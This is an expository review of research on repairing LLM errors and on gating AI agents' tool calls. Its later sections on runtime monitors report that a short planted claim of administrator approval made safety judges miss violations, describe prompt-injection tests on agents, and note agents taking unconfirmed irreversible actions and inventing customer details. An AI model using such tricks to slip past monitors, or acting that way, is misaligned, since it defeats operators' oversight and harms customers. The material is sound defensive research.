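Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of repairing unsupported text in the output of models that are given relevant documents to use when they answer. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which human annotators had marked every passage that the source didn't support. A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test responses. The annotators had marked unsupported text in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203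 responses with unsupported text, so the system never repaired them.

A program split the 916 responses into 7,926 claims. For each one, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the source supported it, and the probabilities of the two words gave a score:

P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The system kept claims that scored at least 0.50. The other 3,014 went to three repairers, each of which adds an option to the one before:

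1. Deletion removes the claim.
2. Source substitution replaces the claim with the source passage that shares the most wording with it, and deletes the claim if that fails the acceptance check.
3. Rewriting asks a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to rewrite the claim. If the rewrite fails the acceptance check, the system tries substitution, then deletion.

The acceptance check rejects a replacement if it contains a number, date or name that isn't in the source. It also uses Qwen-2.5-32B to score the edited text again. Because the same model finds faults and approves repairs, it may approve a repair that is still wrong.

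One summary contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details, while substitution and rewriting kept the supported one. Substitution gave "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting gave "She could face 15 years in prison."

Substitution worked less well on a restaurant description. It replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supports the new sentence, but the sentence doesn't describe the atmosphere.

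Three language models then judged whether each response still contained unsupported text:

| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept or replaced | 7,926 | 4,912 | 5,678 | 6,284 |
| Average share of text kept | 100% | 64.3% | About 75% | 80.1% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
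| Judged faulty by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion left the fewest faulty responses and rewriting left the most, according to all three judges, though the difference between substitution and rewriting in Llama's ratings was small enough to be chance. Repairs that kept more text also left more text that the judges considered unsupported. The rewriting method still resorted to deleting more than half of the claims. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed the acceptance check. The system replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642.

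Many of the claims sent for repair may have been sound. Mulakkayala and colleagues matched 6,921 claims to the annotators' markings. The verifier flagged 2,584 of them, but the annotators had marked only 1,035 of those, a precision of 0.401. Its recall was much better, at 0.858. A stricter threshold that sent only claims scoring below 0.10 for repair would have raised precision only to 0.464 and lowered recall to 0.789.

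Responses contained almost nine claims on average, so each had many chances to trigger a false alarm. The system edited 83.5% of the responses that the annotators considered clean, compared with 98.1% of the faulty ones. On average, deletion removed a quarter of the text from the clean responses, and rewriting removed a tenth. The annotators may have missed some unsupported claims, so it is unclear from the study how many of these edits did damage.

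The single threshold of 0.50 also affected some tasks more than others, sending half of the claims in answers to questions for repair but only a third of those in summaries. The threshold was close to the median support score for claims in answers (0.56) but far below the median for claims in summaries (0.97).

### How far the judges agree

The judges agree on which repair leaves the fewest faults but differ on how much each repair helps. Deletion reduced the share of faulty responses by 39 percentage points according to Qwen and 4 according to Gemma. Rewriting reduced it by 28 points according to Qwen and 1.5 according to Gemma.

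Mulakkayala and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between pairs of judges, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. For agreement with the human labels on the original responses, κ was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma.

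Gemma's score is so low because it called almost every response faulty. It agreed with the annotators on about 81% of the original responses, but a judge that gave "faulty" verdicts at random, as often as Gemma did, would agree on about 80%, because the annotators labelled 740 of the 916 responses faulty. All three judges were bad at recognising clean responses. Qwen correctly passed 26% of them, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%.

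Because of these results, Mulakkayala and colleagues can't estimate how many faults each repair removed. They also can't recommend one of the repairs, because nobody assessed whether the repaired responses were complete, readable or useful. The measure of text kept doesn't capture these qualities, since it counts the irrelevant sentence about the menu as a success.

They consider the ranking of the three repairs more reliable because all the judges agree on it. But the judges may share a bias towards deletion. Shorter responses contain fewer claims that a judge might reject, including sound claims it would wrongly call unsupported, so removing text at random would probably also lower the share judged faulty.

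## Calculating whether a repair is worth making

A repair can correct errors, but it can also introduce new ones into outputs that were right. Comparing the error rates before and after the repair shows only the difference between these two effects. To measure them separately, an engineer has to compare each output before and after the repair.

### The before-and-after table

If someone labels each output right or wrong before and after the repair, by the same rule both times, there are four possible results:

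| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | Kept | Damaged |
| Wrong before | Repaired | Still wrong |

The repair helps if it repairs more outputs than it damages. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, filled in this table for two small models and 500 arithmetic problems. Each model first solved the problems alone. It then solved them again after reading the other model's worked solution:

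| Model answering | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, with Mistral's solution | 305 | 114 | 32 | 49 | 83.8% to 67.4% |
| Mistral, with Llama 3.2's solution | 163 | 10 | 263 | 64 | 34.6% to 85.2% |

In the first row, the second attempt repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers (40%) and damaged 114 of 419 right ones (27%). Accuracy fell even though the repair rate was higher than the damage rate, because Llama started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones.

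The test has to be paired, with the same outputs labelled before and after repair. Otherwise the totals don't determine the four counts. Reitich demonstrates this with results published in 2024 by Huang, Chen and colleagues. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. It may have damaged 8 right answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones. Both possibilities fit the totals, but they would call for different changes to the system.

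Pairing also makes it easier to judge whether a change is due to chance. The usual method is McNemar's test, which excludes the outputs that stayed the same and calculates the probability of a split between repaired and damaged outputs at least as uneven as the one observed, if both were equally likely.

### The error rate after repair

Most systems repair only the outputs that a detector flags, so the result also depends on the detector. Let e0 be the share of outputs that are wrong before repair, r the detector's recall, φ its false-alarm rate, R the repair rate and D the damage rate.

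1. Of all outputs, a share e0 is wrong. The detector flags a fraction r of these, and the repairer fixes a fraction R of the flagged ones. This removes e0·r·R from the error rate.
2. The other outputs, a share 1 − e0, are right. The detector flags a fraction φ of these by mistake, and the repairer breaks a fraction D of the flagged ones. This adds (1 − e0)·φ·D.
3. Outputs without a flag stay as they were.

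The error rate after repair, e1, is therefore

e1 = e0(1 − r·R) + (1 − e0)·φ·D.

In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, of which 2% were wrong, the detector flagged 180 wrong outputs and 490 right ones. Suppose the repairer fixes 60% of the wrong outputs it receives and breaks 20% of the right ones. It then fixes 108 and breaks 98, so 670 attempted repairs lower the error rate only from 2% to 1.9%. If it broke 25% of the right ones, or about 122, the company would do better to leave every output alone.

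The repair lowers the error rate if

e0·r·R > (1 − e0)·φ·D.

In these symbols, the earlier formula for precision is e0·r / (e0·r + (1 − e0)·φ). Dividing both sides of the inequality by its denominator, the share of outputs flagged, gives

precision × R > (1 − precision) × D,

which rearranges to

precision > D / (R + D).

In the example, the detector's precision is 27%, just above the break-even precision of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. With a damage rate of 25%, the break-even precision would rise to 29%, which is above the detector's precision. Break-even precision depends only on the repairer, so a detector's precision alone doesn't show whether acting on its flags will help.

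Three papers from 2026 give this relation in different notation. Polat, Kurban and colleagues prove the formula for the error rate in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. Hegde proves the rule for precision in *Detection Is Not Enough*. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues derive a rule for what they call the miss rate, the share of required facts that an answer gets wrong or leaves out.

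| Quantity | Symbol above | Polat and colleagues | Hegde | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before repair | e0 | e₀ | | m |
| Recall | r | r_d | | |
| False-alarm rate | φ | φ | | |
| Precision | precision | π | π | |
| Repair rate | R | r_p | R | f |
| Damage rate | D | ρ | D | d |
| Break-even point | D/(R + D) | follows from Δ = 0 | π* = D/(R + D) | m* = d/(f + d) |

Polat and colleagues write Δ for the fall in the error rate, e0 − e1. Setting Δ to zero gives Hegde's threshold. Guo and colleagues measure their rates by repairing every draft, which is equivalent to using a detector that flags everything. The precision of such a detector equals the error rate, so their threshold applies to m instead of precision. Reitich gives the same condition for repairing every output, but writes it in terms of the accuracy before repair.

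### A repairer with a database

Polat and colleagues tested their system on 528 questions about chemistry and materials, with four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. A program searches each answer for claims it can check, like a molecular formula, and looks them up in public databases such as PubChem. If a claim doesn't match the database, the system gives the model the correct value and has it answer again.

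Among answers with a readable formula, this reduced the share whose formula was wrong from 22% to 4%. The detector caught 82% of the wrong formulas, and the model corrected 97% of those. Without the damage term, the equation for e1 predicts an error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. If missing and unreadable formulas also count as failures, the corrected system still failed 25% of the time.

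Most of the improvement came from Qwen, whose error rate fell from 46% to 1%, and DeepSeek, whose error rate fell from 20% to 2%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 8% and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 0%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

The results varied by type of claim. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and a space group describes a crystal's symmetry.

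| Claim | Error rate before | Answers compared | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 22% | 444 | 86 | 6 |
| Formation energy | 31% | 369 | 45 | 18 |
| Space group | 6% | 258 | 5 | 7 |

Across the types of claim, the model corrected 80% to 97% of the errors the detector flagged, but the detector's recall ranged from 19% to 94%. Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck. Recall was lowest for formation energy, where the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. Qwen got 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the detector caught none of the 57 correctable errors, so Qwen hardly improved.

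The counts for formation energy probably also include changes the repairer didn't make. About 114 of the 369 answers were initially wrong, so a recall of 19% would mean about 22 correct flags, yet 45 answers went from wrong to right. The corrected answers came from new runs of the models, so some answers probably changed without being flagged.

Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which asked the model the same question eight times and flagged the answer if the results varied too much. Recall for formation energy rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or rose. The detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's values, including 94% of the correct ones, and only 28% of the values it flagged were wrong. At that precision, repairs help only if the repair rate is more than 2.6 times the damage rate. This detector also had no correct value to pass on, so the model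 had to guess again, and only 46% of the values it regenerated became correct.

Polat and colleagues separately tested another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which got half of its formulas wrong. It wrote them with subscript characters, as in C₉H₈O₄, but the detector could read only ordinary digits. Recall was therefore close to zero, and the system left the errors in place. A simple conversion of subscripts to ordinary digits would have helped more here than a better repairer.

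Correcting a fact may also fail to correct the answer that depends on it. In 52 further tasks, the models had to work out a quantity, such as the mass of a molecule, from a formula or an energy. Accuracy was 83% without correction and 80% when the system corrected only the underlying facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Many flags concerned facts that didn't affect the answer, and the resulting repairs broke 8% of the answers that had been right. When the system also calculated and supplied the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%, with 19 answers repaired and 5 damaged.

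If a model makes no errors, e0 is zero and the formula reduces to e1 = φ·D, so repair can only do harm. On 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 100% before repair, and 97% and 94% respectively after it. All of the new errors followed false alarms, and correcting an outdated reference value eliminated them.

### A repairer that only tries again

Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on 1,319 school-level maths problems from the standard GSM8K test set. It got only 27.8% of them right on its first attempt. The detector checks the equations in the model's written solution with an algebra program and looks for signs of error such as unused numbers. If it flags the solution, the model tries the problem again with worked examples chosen for the type of error diagnosed, and the second answer replaces the first.

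The detector flagged 540 solutions, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. The retries repaired 58 of those 473 answers and damaged 50 of the 67 right ones:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 317 | 50 | 367 |
| Wrong before | 58 | 894 | 952 |
| Total | 375 | 944 | 1,319 |

R is therefore 12.3% and D is 74.6%, so the break-even precision is 0.746/(0.123 + 0.746), or 85.9%. The detector's precision was less than two percentage points higher. The 540 retries repaired 58 answers and damaged 50, a net gain of eight right answers. If repair and damage were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

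One of the problems shows why repair was so hard. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the other nine for $2 each, so she earns $18. The model multiplied the 16 eggs by the 3 she eats, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and answered 82. Every equation is correct, so the detector found nothing wrong. Even if it had flagged the solution, there would have been no faulty line to fix, because the plan was wrong from the first step.

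Two thirds of the model's wrong solutions contained no false equation. Hegde estimates that only about 16% had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. For the rest, a repair means solving the whole problem again, which the model has already failed to do once.

He used the formula to estimate what various improvements would achieve, with everything else unchanged:

| Change | Net gain in right answers |
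|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| No damage | 58 |
| Perfect precision, still 540 flags | 66 |
| Repair rate doubled | 66 |
| Every wrong answer flagged and no right ones | 117 |
| Repair rate of 50% | 187 |

Hegde concludes that repair is the bottleneck. The estimates are rough, because a better detector would flag different errors, which might be easier or harder to repair. He also tried a better source of evidence, a test that changes a number in the problem and checks whether the model's new answer matches what its written steps predict. When this test was used to choose between the first and second answers, it gave 15 more right answers than the first attempt alone, which is still not enough to rule out chance.

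His calibration figures are useful for setting a detector's threshold. They come from 1,500 training problems, where R was 16.1%, D was 76.5% and the break-even precision was 82.6%:

| Share of solutions flagged | Precision | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.3% | +20.4 |
| 20% | 95.7% | +36.3 |
| 40% | 90.7% | +44.7 |
| 50% | 88.0% | +37.4 |
| 70% | 82.1% | −5.0 |
| 100% | 71.2% | −158.5 |

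Flagging half the solutions gains less than flagging 40%, even though its precision of 88% is well above the break-even. Only 116 of the extra 150 flags are on wrong solutions, a precision of 77%, so the extra flags do more harm than good. An engineer can find the best threshold by comparing the break-even with the precision of the last flags added, because the average precision over all flags can stay above the break-even long after new flags have started to do more harm than good.

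### Why the two studies disagree about the bottleneck

The chemistry and maths studies are compatible. The gain from repair is e0·r·R, so it's limited mainly by whichever of recall and the repair rate is low. In the chemistry study, the repairer was given the missing fact and only had to add it to the answer. In the maths study, LLaMA-2 got no new information about the problem, so it had to work out by itself what it had just missed.

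For chemical formulas, raising the repair rate from 97% to 100% would lower the error rate by about half a percentage point, while raising the detector's recall from 82% to 100% would lower it by almost four points. For the maths problems, perfect detection would gain 117 correct answers, while a perfect repair rate with the existing detector would gain 423, even if repairs did the same damage.

The second detector in the chemistry study supports this explanation. With the same models and the same kind of question, recall rose sharply, but the new flags didn't include a correct value, and accuracy didn't improve.

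Giving a corrector more information can also reduce the damage it does to correct outputs. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares speech-transcript correctors that receive only the text with correctors that also receive the audio. When correcting another system's transcripts, the text-only version introduced changes that counted as errors into 18.1%, 4.0% and 13.8% of the error-free drafts in three collections. With the audio, the figures were 2.6%, 3.0% and 6.9%. In one case, the audio allowed the corrector to change "see you soon" to "seizure", a repair that the text alone could hardly justify. These rates are rough, because some of the collections had few error-free drafts and some of the changes affected only spelling or punctuation.

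A low repair rate is harmless if the damage rate is even lower. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector that reads the model's internal state flagged 178 wrong calculation steps and 22 right ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, but with most wordings of the request, all 22 right ones stayed right. When D is zero, the break-even precision is also zero, so any correct flag can help, although most of the extra computation achieves nothing.

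### Self-correction without outside information

The simplest way to repair an answer is to ask the same model to review it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found no study in which this worked for general tasks with only the model's own feedback. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable external feedback or large-scale training to self-correct.

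Polat and colleagues got a similar result with newer models. Without the database, asking the models to criticise and revise their answers changed the error rates for formulas and crystals by at most one point. For formation energy, revision repaired 35 answers and damaged 55. A model can't recover a compound's formation energy by reconsidering its answer if it never learned the value. A longer procedure, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, didn't help either.

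Noticing an error and correcting it seem to be largely separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. When the models also received their own guesses about where the error was, they corrected fewer errors. These are older models, and the Claude model's correction rate reached 60.8% after repeated rounds of reflection.

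The most accurate model in that study, a DeepSeek model that got 94% of its answers right, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are the hard ones. At that accuracy, the model gives almost 16 right answers for every wrong one, so reviewing every answer would raise accuracy only if it made fewer than about 1.1% of the right answers wrong.

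Some failures to self-correct have a cause other than the model lacking the fact. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own output that they catch in text from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty output reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, so the models evidently could find many of these errors. But prompting a model to doubt every answer could also increase the damage rate. A test of this method therefore needs right answers as well as wrong ones.

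### Calibrated Answer Repair

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce harmful edits by limiting when and how the model may change an answer. Their system, Calibrated Answer Repair, answers questions about company accounts from supplied documents. A typical mistake in this task is to copy a real figure from the wrong year. A model asked only to check the answer may confirm that the figure is in the report and miss the error. It can also make a correct answer wrong. In one of their examples, a draft correctly says that spending rose 12.4%, from $1,142 million to $1,284 million. The reviewing model divides the increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one and changes the answer to 11.1%.

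The system handles each draft in four steps:

1. A diagnostic call to the model asks five yes-or-no questions about the draft, one for each broad type of error, such as a missing fact or a figure attached to the wrong year. A statistical model uses the answers and features of the text to predict the draft's miss rate.
2. A gate compares the prediction with the break-even point, d/(f + d). If the prediction is lower, the user gets the original draft.
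3. If the gate opens, the system chooses a targeted check, based on errors the model made on similar questions in the past. It also points the model to the passage or calculation to inspect.
4. The model may either add up to 80 tokens or replace at most two passages covering no more than 20% of the draft. A program rejects edits that break the format, and if no valid edit remains, the draft stays as it was.

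Guo and colleagues tested this with three models on three sets of financial questions and compared it with four other ways of checking a draft. The break-even column below is D/(R + D), calculated from their average rates:

| Method | Missed facts recovered | Correct facts damaged | Break-even miss rate | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generic check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% | 3,417 |
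| Three generic checks and a vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 36% | 10,467 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 11,960 |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% | 8,240 |
| Calibrated Answer Repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 13% | 5,343 |

Chain-of-Verification answers checking questions separately before revising the draft, and RARR looks for evidence on each claim and makes small edits where they disagree.

The generic check's break-even is 6.7/(8.1 + 6.7), or about 45%, so it improves an average set of drafts only if they miss more than that share of the required facts. On FinQA, the set where the three models did best, one generic check lowered the accuracy of all of them.

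Calibrated Answer Repair had the best balance of recovery and damage, though RARR came close. Calibrated Answer Repair used 56% more tokens than one generic check and 35% fewer than RARR. Its final answers scored 2.7 to 5.9 percentage points higher than the unedited drafts across all nine combinations of model and question set. The recovery and damage figures rely on Claude Sonnet 5's judgments of whether an answer contains each fact, which agreed with human decisions in 92% of 400 cases.

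The rates in the table include drafts that the gate excluded from repair. The gate allowed repair for 54% of drafts, and among those the system recovered 20.3% of the missed facts and damaged 5.3% of the correct ones. The predictions that control the gate are off by about 15 percentage points on average. Compared with repairing every draft, using the gate increased the share of required facts in the answers by only 0.8 to 1.5 points.

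The edit limit seems to have mattered more. On the FinRank questions, Qwen3-14B scored 31.1% with its unedited drafts and 35.6% with the full system, but only 27.4% when it could rewrite freely. That test had only 135 questions, so the gap between the last two scores is 11 answers. A second test with 1,147 questions and a different model showed the same pattern, with 70.2% for the drafts, 73.0% for the full system and 69.0% for free rewriting.

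Measuring f and d required between 910 and 6,251 labelled questions for each set. A company without such data could still adopt the edit limit, but it would have to guess where to set the gate.

### Repeating the repair

If the system reviews every output again and again, and R and D stay the same in each round, the accuracy p changes by

p(next) = p × (1 − D) + (1 − p) × R.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the limit of this process, R/(R + D) in the symbols used here. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two-state model to work out when another round helps.

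The error rate therefore approaches the break-even point, D/(R + D), whether it starts above or below it. If a company repeatedly applied the generic financial check to drafts that miss 20% of the required facts, the miss rate would rise to about 24% after one round and 40% after ten, approaching 45%. In practice, R and D would probably change between rounds because the easy repairs come first.

### When the break-even rule misleads

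R and D are averages over many outputs, so a repair that helps on average can still consistently harm one kind of question. Reitich tested how well these rates predict accuracy on new arithmetic problems from the same source. When the new problems had the same mix of difficulty levels as the originals, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When the new problems were all of a single difficulty level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

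The rates can also change when a system goes into use. Hegde's repair rate fell from 16.1% on the training problems to 12.3% on the test problems, which raised the break-even precision from 82.6% to 85.9%. The diagnosis of the error was correct almost always on the training problems but only 59% of the time on the test problems.

Even a small change to the repair prompt can affect how often the model breaks a correct output. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given material from another model. An engineer who changes the prompt, the model or the supplied context therefore has to measure R and D again.

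Improving the model can make a useful repair step harmful. When the model is 75% accurate, a repair step applied to every output breaks even if it fixes wrong outputs at three times the rate it damages correct ones. At 95% accuracy, it must fix them at 19 times that rate. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old repair step may lose some of the benefit of the upgrade.

The basic rule also treats every error as equally costly. If damaging a right output costs k times as much as fixing a wrong one is worth, and each repair attempt costs s on the same scale, the rule becomes

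precision > (k·D + s) / (R + k·D).

Ignoring the cost of retries, the break-even precision in Hegde's test rises from 85.9% to 92.4% if each damaged answer is counted twice. The detector's precision of 87.6% is then too low, and the net gain of 8 becomes a net loss of 42.

The before-and-after table can miss harm in outputs that are wrong both before and after the repair. In one medical transcript in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, the text-only corrector replaced one wrong drug name with another. This doesn't change the error rate, but the new name may be more dangerous to the patient or harder for a doctor to recognise as a mistake.

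## Stopping an action before it runs

An agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, for example to look up an order, pay a refund or delete a file. A company can withhold or rewrite a faulty summary before anyone reads it. But once an agent has paid a refund, the company can only ask for the money back, and a deleted file may be gone for good. A detector that runs on the log afterwards can record the harm but is too late to prevent it.

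To prevent harm, the check has to run after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool executes it. A detector in that position is a gate that either lets the call through or blocks it. If it blocks the call, the model usually receives an error message instead of the tool's result.

Checks made after an action runs are especially unreliable when the tool accepts forbidden calls. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the fare rules forbid it. In 78% of the failures they observed with a small model, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

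### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

In the theory of runtime enforcement, a monitor is sound if everything it releases complies with the rule, and transparent if it leaves compliant runs unchanged. Like guards on text, monitors are useful only if they do well on both measures.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program's actions and halts it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a run breaks at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo the breach, such as "Never pay out more than 500 euros a day." The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* add that such a monitor accepts or rejects each run on the evidence of that run alone. A monitor that sees only one customer's conversation therefore can't enforce a rule that two customers must receive equal treatment.

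*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studied monitors that can do more than halt the program. An edit automaton can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action on the program's behalf. The paper proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The taxonomy by Falcone, Krstić and colleagues classifies both kinds of monitor as active.

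Suppose the rule is "confirm before refund", meaning the agent may not pay a refund until the customer has confirmed the amount. The agent finds the order and immediately proposes a refund of 80 euros.

1. A halting monitor stops the run before the refund. Nobody has broken the rule, but the customer gets neither a refund nor an explanation.
2. A monitor that can suppress actions blocks the refund and lets the agent continue. The agent can ask the customer, receive a yes and propose the refund again, and this time the monitor lets it through.
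3. A monitor that can also insert actions holds the refund, asks the customer itself and releases the refund after a yes. It can insert the question but not the answer, so if the customer says no, the refund never goes out.

All three are sound and transparent for this rule. They differ in what happens to the customer after a violation.

Now suppose that every refund must eventually have a confirmation, but the two can come in either order. A halting monitor that stops an unconfirmed refund would interrupt runs that were going to comply, and one that allows it can't take the money back if the confirmation never comes. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the confirmation arrives and then release both, so the sequence the agent proposed is unchanged but finishes later.

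Holding an action until a later step occurs is awkward for an agent, which usually waits for the result of one call before it writes the next. For example, if the monitor holds a refund until confirmation arrives, and the agent waits for the refund tool to reply before asking for confirmation, neither the refund nor the confirmation will happen.

Basin (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. For example, a monitor can enforce "no refunds after 14 days" by blocking late refunds, but it can't enforce "every refund within 14 days" this way because it can't stop the deadline from passing.

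### What a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* applies this theory to agents that use tools. A gate's decision is based on the actions already carried out, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list. Before the proposed action runs, the gate must allow it, block it or substitute another. The transparency standard for these gates is stricter than the one for edit automata. Each compliant action must go through unchanged at the step where the agent proposes it, so holding a compliant refund for later does not meet the standard.

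The main theorem covers rules that at least one run can satisfy. A sound and transparent gate exists for such a rule exactly when two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- A simple machine can recognise whether the actions so far are still acceptable. The machine has a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, such as the amount paid to each recipient today.

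The gate runs this machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would put the machine into a bad state. Gates are therefore strictly weaker than edit automata, which can enforce rules that gates can't, such as the second refund rule. Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't allow it to enforce more rules, although a substitute may be more useful to the agent than a block.

The theorem assumes that the answers to the questions are always right. This is reasonable for a daily spending cap or a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws the agent's access. It is much less reasonable for a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, because the judge that has to recognise personal data in free text can make mistakes.

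With a fallible judge, the gate has to trade missed violations against blocked compliant actions. For a single decision in fixed conditions, the information available to the judge determines the lowest possible false-alarm rate for each miss rate, and no other way of processing the same information can improve on it. Over a long run the misses add up. If each proposal is a violation with probability q, and the gate independently misses a share β of violations, the chance that at least one gets through in H actions is

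1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

With q at 10%, β at 5% and 20 actions, that is about 9.5%.

An engineer can use labelled violations to set a threshold that guarantees the expected share of unsafe runs stays below δ, provided that future violations resemble the labelled ones. The method limits the miss rate at each step to δ/H, where H is the number of steps in a run. The only threshold that meets this limit may be one that blocks everything. This happened to all 23 judges tested on 132 short instructions with a target of 5% for a single step. The collection contained only 35 violations, and each threshold was set on about half of them, which is too few to support a 5% guarantee with any other threshold. With a target of 10%, a gate using Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

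Attackers can break the assumption on purpose. Adding a 16-token claim that an administrator had already given approval raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

An engineer might want a program that checks whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. No program can do this for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. The check is possible for a more restricted rule language that still covers spending caps, quotas and withdrawn access.

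### A block changes what the agent does next

The theorem about sound and transparent gates also assumes that a block doesn't affect what the agent does next. In practice, the agent sees the error and reacts to it. Two agents that behave identically without a gate may react differently to a block, with one stopping and the other trying a different violation. Logs from before the gate was installed would look the same for both agents, so they can't be used to predict how often the gate will have to intervene.

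*What Can Be Enforced?* tests this with a small agent that reads data containing planted instructions, over 949 runs in each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped almost all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried. The larger judge's effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. A gate can therefore lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided, although some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

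### The Verifier Tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blocking an agent's bad actions leads it to complete tasks successfully while following the rules. The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and changes records in a database. A task counts as a success if the final database matches the correct one.

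They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model ran every task three times in each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs:

- In the basic design, the model proposes tool calls and the system carries them out immediately.
- In Triad, the same model plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the call and a verifier approves or rejects it.
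- Triad-Safety is the same, except that the verifier's prompt also contains the company's specific rules.

A separate program then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing records before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using invented details such as a made-up customer number. A safe success is a success without any of these. The table gives the overall success rate, with the safe success rate in brackets:

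| Model and tasks | Basic | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals (for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks). Safe success was still below 5% in every setting but one. They conclude that agents are bad at finding a compliant alternative, even though verifiers are good at spotting violations.

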